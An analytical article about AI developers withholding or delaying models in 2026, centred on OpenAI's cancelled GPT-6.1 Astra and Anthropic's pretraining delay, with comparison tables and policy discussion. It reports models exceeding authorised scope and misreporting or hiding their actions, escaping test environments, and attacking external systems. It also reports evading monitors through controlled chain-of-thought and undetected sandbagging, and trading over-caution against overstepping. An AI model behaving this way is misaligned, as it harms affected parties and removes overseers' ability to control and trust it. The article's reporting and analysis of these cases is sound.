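On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April mainly because hackers might misuse it. In the autumn both companies also worried that a model might do harmful things nobody had asked it to do, a risk that begins as soon as the developer's own staff start using the model.

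### Two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI could have announced GPT-6.1 Astra at its developer conference on 29 September. The day before, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the model, and OpenAI confirmed this within hours. The model was meant to succeed GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help.

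Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. According to Gangwar, the model had used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission, and had tried to hide what it did or failed to do.

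Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix an error in its billing program. The agent finds that the fix requires a change to the customer database, which it isn't allowed to change. It should stop and ask. An agent with the first fault changes the database anyway, and if it also has the second, it reports that it changed only the billing program. The two faults are worse together because the company would normally rely on the report to learn that the agent had gone too far.

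OpenAI described the misreporting as deception, but a model that has lost track of a long job can also give a false report. The user is misled in both cases. The difference matters more to the developer, because better record-keeping might prevent errors caused by confusion but would do little about a model that has learned to conceal things.

Jain described a trade-off between exceeding instructions and giving up too easily. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent can finish 80 of 100 jobs within its instructions and the other 20 only by exceeding them. A cautious model stops at all 20 but also gives up on 15 of the permissible jobs, so it finishes 65. A persistent model finishes all 80 and oversteps on ten of the rest, so it finishes 90. A test that counts only finished jobs would score the persistent model higher, and training that rewards finishing would reinforce its behaviour.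 OpenAI was trying to build a model that could work longer on its own, which may have led to one that continued when it should have stopped.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI told the public that the model had got worse, but outsiders could not tell by how much. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, from 29 September, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, noted there that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation.

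System cards usually come out at launch, so the public may learn less about a model that fails its safety tests than about one that passes. OpenAI had a weaker excuse for silence than Anthropic had in April, when describing unrepaired software flaws would have helped attackers. Disclosing a failure rate on two alignment tests would have helped them very little.

The decision is still some evidence that the problem was real, because OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away and drew attention to a fault in its own product. Baronchelli thought it peculiar that people debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. His comparison supports withholding the model, but car buyers can usually find out how often the brakes failed.

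### How GPT-6 Astra had behaved

OpenAI had tested whether GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, would go beyond its instructions, partly because of events that summer. Models from several companies had escaped from internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In one incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

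OpenAI built a test, informed by that incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authority. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public product. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's launch announcement.

GPT-6 Astra improved less in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that employees had given Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop from 48% to zero came from a test designed to provoke one kind of misbehaviour, while the simulation covered a wider range of faults in everyday programming work.

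A score of zero doesn't rule out failures. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can usually rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million comparable jobs. Most ordinary jobs are much less tempting than the test, so the real number would probably be far lower, but it can't be calculated from the score.

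OpenAI made a similar point on 9 September, six days after the launch. According to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model, and how a *honeypot* test, which tempts a model to misbehave, related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. These details matter because a model trained on situations like those in a test may have learned to pass that test without becoming more restrained elsewhere.

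If OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra on the test where GPT-6 Astra had scored zero, a single failure would have given the new model a worse result than the old one. Jain's description suggests a larger decline than that, at least for misreporting. Ray reported that OpenAI considered the levels of deception high.

GPT-6 Astra also had a weakness that makes misreporting harder to catch. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra could control this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

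OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide. But if GPT-6.1 Astra inherited the same control over its reasoning, OpenAI would have had a model that gave false reports more often and whose written reasoning was a poor way to check them.

### GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra

News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had dropped the model or only delayed it. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay in the headline, and Gangwar thought OpenAI might still launch it later. "Shelved" turned out to be more accurate, because the next Astra model OpenAI released was GPT-6.2.

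OpenAI did release a smaller model with the same version number, GPT-6.1 Sol. Before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* described GPT-6.1 Sol as offering "near-Astra performance for complex work at a lower cost" and still listed GPT-6 Astra as the most intelligent model. Sol's release shows that OpenAI had rejected one model rather than a whole generation, although the shared version number does not show that the two models had the same training or faults. Because Sol was available, customers lost less than the cancellation might suggest.

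GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a new Astra model. That short delay was worthwhile to avoid releasing an agent that exceeded its instructions, even if it did so fairly rarely.

The launch of a successor does not prove that OpenAI fixed either fault. The most direct evidence would be the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same two evaluations, with a separate figure for giving up too early. The separate figure is needed because a model could improve its score for staying within bounds by abandoning more jobs.

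Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not address the cause, and he wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. Tests written after the training had finished and records of how often GPT-6.2 Astra oversteps in real use would provide some of that evidence.

### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei's announcement two weeks later caused more confusion because his essay described several delays. The six-week delay applies to *pretraining*, the first stage of training, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) made clear. Johnson reported it as a delay to a model's release, and Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, is worded similarly.

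| What Anthropic held up | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To secure the weights and improve alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improved | The classifiers were below the standard that more capable models need |
| Full use of one frontier model by employees | While testing continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |

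The first delay has no close precedent among the earlier cases, because it concerned a model that did not exist yet and so could not be withheld, shelved or pulled. The second is a postponed launch, similar to Anthropic's wait for better safeguards before it released Claude Fable 5.

Delaying the training makes sense for the two problems Amodei named. A developer has to clean up the pretraining data before the model learns from it, and secure its computers before they hold a model that someone could steal. It can still improve its safeguard classifiers after training.

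Anthropic's plans for the extra time fit this reasoning. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, reports that the company plans to find and fix security flaws, build highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, replace outside software with its own, and clean both its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning tasks. Nolan reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

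### How much the delay costs Anthropic

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. Six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reported. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks of late 2026 as it did in 12 weeks of late 2025.

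The real loss will be smaller, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. Amodei wrote in a footnote that this would let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The team can keep testing ideas on small models and use the best ideas when the large run begins.

Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45. A single day's rise has many possible causes and does not prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, but it does weaken the idea that shareholders would punish any company that slows down for safety.

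The rise also gives sceptics a reason to suspect that the delay was a public relations exercise. Anthropic was under unusual pressure. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, Nolan reported, and a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety had just called the company unsafe. Rumours were also circulating that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought them overblown. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

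Outsiders can do little to test his account. A training run can start late for technical reasons, and only Anthropic knows whether it would have been ready in November. The transfer of more than 100 employees is better evidence than the delay itself, because it takes people away from building models and those employees know whether it happened.

Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. This condition would be more credible if the company published its measures of progress in advance, so that others could see whether it had met them before it started training.

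### Leading by example

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defended the delay as part of a "Race to the Top." In this strategy, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people join the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down. Those employers then become more interested in the practice. Amodei conceded that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

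The argument depends on whether rivals copy difficult practices as readily as easy ones. Amodei's account of recruitment is an insider's recollection, though companies competing for scarce researchers plausibly notice such things. Postponing a training run is a much greater sacrifice than publishing a policy, and a rival can gain from the delay by not pausing. Anthropic kept its first Claude private in 2022, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

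Amodei proposed a law that could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. He does not want companies to depend on good examples alone. Johnson reported that Amodei also considered limiting the computing power used for AI research, but preferred the first approach because it gives developers a reason to build safer technology. Such a law would remove the main disadvantage of a voluntary delay, at least among American companies, since competitors would have to meet the same conditions.

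### Risks that remain inside the company

Withholding a model from the public works best against misuse. A developer has far fewer employees than customers, and it can identify and monitor its employees, so a criminal would have to steal the weights or recruit an insider. Withholding is less effective against misalignment, because a model can exceed its instructions when working for an engineer at OpenAI as well as for a paying customer, and the engineer may have given it access to valuable code and powerful computers.

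Models can have fewer safeguards when their developer uses them internally than when the public uses them. Before it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which its internal agents attacked that company. This implies that the agents were running without those safeguards. If so, customers of OpenAI's public products were better protected from this behaviour than Hugging Face was.

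OpenAI has since tightened its internal rules. It now isolates GPT-6 Astra and similar models more strictly, encrypts saved versions of them and monitors everything the agents do, including their chains of thought. A model must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use it. After the cancellation, Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe during internal work as well as in its products, Ray reported.

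Davis (2026), in a short summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, wrote that OpenAI would use the cancelled model's base model for further research. This may be reasonable, because the faults could have come from later stages of training, and researchers need to study a misbehaving model to find out why it misbehaves. Studying it in isolation is also much safer than letting it do the company's everyday programming.

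Research is also where an internal model could do the most lasting damage. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of Anthropic's faster progress. If a model that misreports its work helps build its successor, it could give its developers false results about the successor's training or safety. Later checks might catch the errors, but the developers would be relying more on AI for those checks too.

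AI companies often use stronger models internally than outsiders can examine. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* uses METR's data to compare Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. On a scale of general capability, the internal models were ahead by an average of about five points, or 5.4 points after adjusting for the period when Fable 5 was offline. The scale does not measure danger, but the gap means that people who judged Anthropic by its public products were consistently looking at weaker models than the company had internally.

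Outside evaluators can narrow that gap. Anthropic has given METR, the biological-risk group SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, so they can study models that the public cannot use instead of relying on system cards. They still depend on Anthropic for that access. Amodei wants legislation to require such evaluators at every frontier company.

### How long should a model wait?

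Several people have proposed that developers should also have to wait before using their own new models. Brinton proposes the simplest rule, that companies should do internal research only with models they have released to the public. He argues that this would let the public see how fast AI is advancing without cutting off the companies' revenue.

His rule works better for misalignment than for misuse. Anthropic had good reasons to give vetted engineers access to Mythos Preview while keeping it from criminals. Under his rule, the company would have had to either release the model early or keep it out of its own research, and a company in a hurry might choose to release it.

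*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed testing period instead. The developer would send an auditor a hash of the model's weights, which identifies that exact version, and could then use the model only for safety testing until the period ended. The developer could keep training it in the meantime. Pausing training too would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and training methods would still improve during the wait, which could lead to a larger jump in capability afterwards.

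| Proposal | Length of the wait | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own trial | 14 days after training | Research to make future models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | The same research, if the model is significantly more capable |
| annawang's rule | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing |
| An idea from the AI Futures Project, a research group | Nine months | Any AI research that the model would assist |
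| Brinton's rule | Until public release | Internal research |

Anthropic's trial is the weakest of these, but it is the only one a company has agreed to follow. Its two-week wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, and the limit covers only one kind of work. Two weeks is still much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic spent checking Mythos Preview before staff could use it widely in February.

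A waiting period is useful only if somebody runs good tests during it. Some faults also take a long time to appear, such as those that arise only in very long tasks or when many agents work together, so annawang would lengthen the wait as models improve. Baronchelli made a related point about GPT-6.1 Astra. His research suggests that tests of individual agents don't always predict group behavior, so a tendency to ignore boundaries could grow as agents interact.

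### Calls for independent oversight

Most of the scientists who approved of OpenAI's decision disliked how the company made it. Barez welcomed a company's willingness to stop a release but said that such choices should not depend only on its voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see" and called for governments to write enforceable rules.

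Amodei agrees that voluntary restraint is not enough. Besides the power to block dangerous models, he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and he would let states set stricter rules than the federal government in most areas. His support makes such a law more likely, but it is also a reason for some caution. Barez warned that companies could capture regulation for their own benefit, and large developers can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones.

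AI development is hardest to regulate before a launch. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argued that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra's faults because OpenAI had planned to sell the model and a newspaper learned that the plan had changed. A law that applied only to released models would not have required OpenAI to disclose anything about it.

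## How the cases compare: reasons, evidence and time bought

The table lists the cases by date. Its last column names the first comparable capability from another source, with the lag in brackets. The lag does not apply where the problem was a fault in the model, because a fault is not a capability that other developers would try to match.

| Model and date | What was held back | Reason given | Evidence published | Who decided | Developer's later release | First comparable elsewhere (lag) |
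|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Feb 2019 | Full weights, data, training code | Misuse | Samples; later a credibility survey | OpenAI | Nov 2019 | OpenGPT-2 (6 months) |
| Imagen and Parti, May and June 2022 | Models and code | Misuse, flawed training data | Informal bias checks | Google | Dec 2023, as Imagen 2 | Stable Diffusion (91 and 61 days) |
| First Claude, mid-2022 | The chatbot | Avoiding a race | None | Anthropic | March 2023 | ChatGPT (about 3 months) |
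| GPT-4, Aug 2022 | Launch | Testing and retraining | System card | OpenAI | March 2023 | None before launch |
| Galactica, Nov 2022 | Demo | A year later: it misled people | Users' examples | Meta | None | Its own open weights (none) |
| VALL-E, Jan 2023 | Model and code | Impersonation, by implication | Voice-similarity scores | Microsoft | None | CosyVoice (18 months) |
| Voicebox, June 2023 | Model and code | Misuse | Similarity scores, detector tests | Meta | None | F5-TTS (16 months) |
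| Voice Engine, March 2024 | Cloning from a recording | Misuse, elections | None | OpenAI | Dec 2025, approved customers | ElevenLabs (none) |
| VASA-1, April 2024 | Model and demo | Impersonation | Realism scores, detector accuracy | Microsoft | Nov 2025, approved customers | Hallo (2 months for short clips) |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Weights, after hours online | Missed toxicity test | None | Microsoft | None | Copies of the model (none) |
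| VALL-E 2, June 2024 | Model and code | Impersonation | Listening tests | Microsoft | None | F5-TTS (4 months) |
| Sora, Dec 2024 | Uploads of people, for most users | Deepfakes | Outside testers' findings | OpenAI | Partly, in Sora 2 | Open portrait animators (none) |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The new version | Flattery | Two accounts of the failure | OpenAI | None | Does not apply |
| gpt-oss, July 2025 | Launch | More safety tests | Worst-case training study | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | Kimi K2 (none) |
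| Gemma, Oct 2025 | Access in AI Studio | Wrong users | None | Google | By April 2026, new version | Its own open weights (none) |
| Seedance 2.0, Feb 2026 | Voices from photos, uploads of people | None official | None | ByteDance | Within days, with identity checks | Not measured |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Public access | Hacking | Exploit counts, UK government tests | Anthropic | June 2026, as Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 (16 days) or GPT-6 Astra (149 days) |
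| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | All access, until 1 July | Export order over jailbreaks | None | US government | 1 July 2026 | Does not apply |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, Sept 2026 | Launch | Deception, exceeding instructions | Two test results, no figures | OpenAI | None | Does not apply |
| Anthropic's next model, Nov 2026 | Start of pretraining | Security and alignment | None | Anthropic | Not yet trained | Does not apply |

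Developers made all but one of these decisions themselves, though a senator's letter preceded Google's removal of Gemma. In most cases they named a danger without measuring it. The clearest exceptions are gpt-oss and Mythos Preview, whose developers tested directly for the abilities they feared.

The lags range from zero to 18 months. In six cases the public did not have to wait, and in three of those (Galactica, WizardLM-2 and Gemma) people already had the weights of the model the company was removing.

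The shorter figure for Mythos Preview ends with GPT-5.5's release, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates to 23 April. The alternative end date is 13 May, by which time the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GPT-5.5. In its trends report, AISI discusses the two models together and describes both as among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

### Judging what a decision changed

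Withholding a model may prevent less harm than the model could do, because people can already do some of the same things with other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools allow its *marginal risk*. They designed their method for models with open weights, but it works equally well for models that developers withhold. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the method in six steps, which the table applies to Meta's Voicebox.

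| Step | Voicebox in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A caller imitates a relative's voice and asks for money |
| Assess the existing risk | Callers already posed as relatives, and companies already sold cloned voices |
| Assess the existing defences | Calling the relative back |
| Show the marginal risk | Better clones than earlier open models made, with no company watching |
| Assess how hard the added risk is to defend against | Calling back still works, but banks' voice checks become less safe |
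| State uncertainties and assumptions | Meta published no test on relatives or banks |

By this measure, publishing Voicebox's weights would have added some risk, mainly because a scammer could have run the model unobserved. A hosted version with a consent check would have added much less, because similar services were already on sale. Marginal risk therefore depends on how a developer releases a model as well as what the model can do.

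Kapoor and colleagues found that the research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models, including for cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that some studies disagreed because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. Most developers in the first table stopped after specifying the threat. OpenAI went furthest, with its tests on gpt-oss.

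A rough calculation shows how marginal risk and lag combine:

harm prevented ≈ (*h*₁ − *h*₀) × *L*

Here *h*₁ is the monthly harm if the developer releases the model, *h*₀ is the monthly harm from existing tools, and *L* is the lag in months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scammers deceive 100 people a month with existing tools and would deceive 130 with the new model. With a 16-month lag, withholding the model prevents (130 − 100) × 16 = 480 cases. If a rival already sells an equivalent model, *L* is zero and withholding has no benefit, however dangerous the model is. This calculation gives an upper estimate because existing tools usually improve during the wait.

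The formula leaves out two effects of withholding a model. People who would have used it well lose its benefits in the meantime, and the developer can use the wait for work that outlasts it, such as the software repairs made through Project Glasswing. For most of the image and voice models, nobody did anything comparable with the time, so withholding them gave no protection after the lag ended.

### One model, three lags

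Voicebox also shows how much the lag depends on what counts as comparable. Meta published the method, so a laboratory with experienced speech engineers had to wait only as long as it took to train a copy. Someone willing to pay a company for cloned voices did not have to wait. Someone who wanted to run a comparable model on their own computer had to wait 16 months, until F5-TTS came out.

The right figure depends on who the developer is worried about. Scammers rarely have a speech laboratory and would prefer that no company could see their requests, which points to 16 months. But many scammers would have settled for a paid service with weak checks.

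### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers have systematically measured how long open-weight models take to match the leading model among recent language models. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, up slightly from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better. They counted the time between the two dates as the lag for that day.

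The index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI needed a rule for deciding when one model was "clearly better" than another. It repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index from each sample. If the open model beat an older leading model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up. This rule favors open models. When Epoch AI instead required a higher score outright, the gap grew from four months to six.

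Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the difference. It scored 151.6, above the eight-month-old GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below the five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its uncertainty range ran from 148.4 to 159.3, however, so under the looser rule it could well have counted as level with Gemini 3 Pro.

The average gap in the index was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI thinks its figures may understate the true gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern.

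AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short hacking tasks but only Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure, for GLM-5.3.

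| Source | Skill measured | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

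These figures do not show when open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview. Counting back six to seven months from Epoch AI's October report gives a period from mid-March to mid-April, which includes Anthropic's announcement of the model on 7 April. Epoch AI may also have had too few public scores to place a restricted model on its index.

A second Epoch AI report, from 29 October, is more telling. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using code that Mozilla publishes before users receive the fixes. Anthropic's biggest worry in April was a model's ability to write exploits. A published fix reveals where the flaw is, so this is easier than attacking Firefox from scratch. Still, less than seven months after Anthropic's announcement, anyone with enough hardware could do part of what the company had tried to keep from criminals.

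### The cases nobody hears about

This comparison cannot include models that companies withheld without saying so. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Outsiders cannot count these unreleased models or tell which reason applied to each.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, links the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent got around OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which exposed users' pictures. OpenAI mentioned the pause while arguing for industry-wide rules, and the public might never have learned of it if the company had not wanted an example of its own restraint.

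The known cases are therefore a skewed sample. They include decisions that companies wanted to publicise and decisions they could not hide because a newspaper found out or users noticed that something had gone. This makes withholding look rarer than it is, and probably more like a publicity exercise.

These cases also leave out models that a company released despite its doubts, unless something went visibly wrong, as with the GPT-4o update, so they cannot show how often companies override safety concerns. To measure that, outsiders would need to know about every model that did badly on a safety test, and how many of those the developer released anyway.

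Prevented harm is hard to see for a different reason. As with GPT-2, a lack of misuse can mean that the caution worked or that the danger was small. The best available check is to see what happens when a comparable model becomes available to everyone. For example, a sharp rise in cloned-voice fraud after F5-TTS came out in October 2024 would suggest that withholding Voicebox had prevented some fraud. But the FBI's separate count of AI-related complaints begins with 2025, so it has no figures from before that release for comparison.

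### When a rival does not wait

Marginal-risk reasoning makes it easier for a company to justify releasing a dangerous model once another company has done so, because the second release adds less risk. OpenAI explicitly adopted this logic in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

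OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's careless release would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to loosen its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has released such a system and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The company must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

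Critics were unconvinced. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure really governed its decisions. They have a point about the condition that OpenAI's safeguards be stronger than the rival's. If safeguards were scored out of 100 and the rival's scored 20, OpenAI could meet that condition with 21. The condition on overall risk is harder to meet, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has been met. The promise to announce any change is probably the most useful protection, since it gives outsiders a chance to object.

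The clause may not last in this form. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, yet on 1 September it rated Astra Critical for hacking under the existing version.

Anthropic changed its policy more drastically. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February, removed that commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments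 "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, models passed most of the quick tests, but this did not prove they were dangerous. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. For example, the strongest security standard that the think tank RAND describes is "currently not possible".

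In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they pointed out that a footnote in the old commitment let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was not matching them. Keeping the promise and then using that exception would have tempted the company to play down the risk. On balance, they preferred that Anthropic be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it would not keep.

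The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, every competitor that has one or will soon have one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Neither situation covers a close race with a careless competitor. A commitment to delay would set Anthropic back most in such a race, and Anthropic thinks delay would also do the least good there.

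Anthropic clarified on 2 April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Five days later it withheld Mythos Preview, and in November it put off training its next model. Dropping the promise evidently did not end the company's restraint, but it left outsiders with less to hold the company to, especially on hacking, since version 3.0 of the policy had also dropped references to cyber operations.

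OpenAI now also argues that restraint requires cooperation between laboratories. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability. Common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit or how a company would pass the check. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI also did not mention any role for government. Without an enforcer, such an agreement would face the same pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise.

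### What the law requires

No law in force by December 2026 appears to set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model. In its February announcement, Anthropic listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as rules that require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which is a much lighter duty than withholding a model.

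SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a promise in one of them to withhold a dangerous model would carry legal weight. But Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic's policy says the company deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the Californian and European rules and leaves practices that go beyond the law to the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). A promise that appears only in a voluntary document is probably harder to enforce.

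Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, the Commerce Department used export controls to similar effect against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. In both systems, developers still largely decide whether to hold a model back before officials step in.
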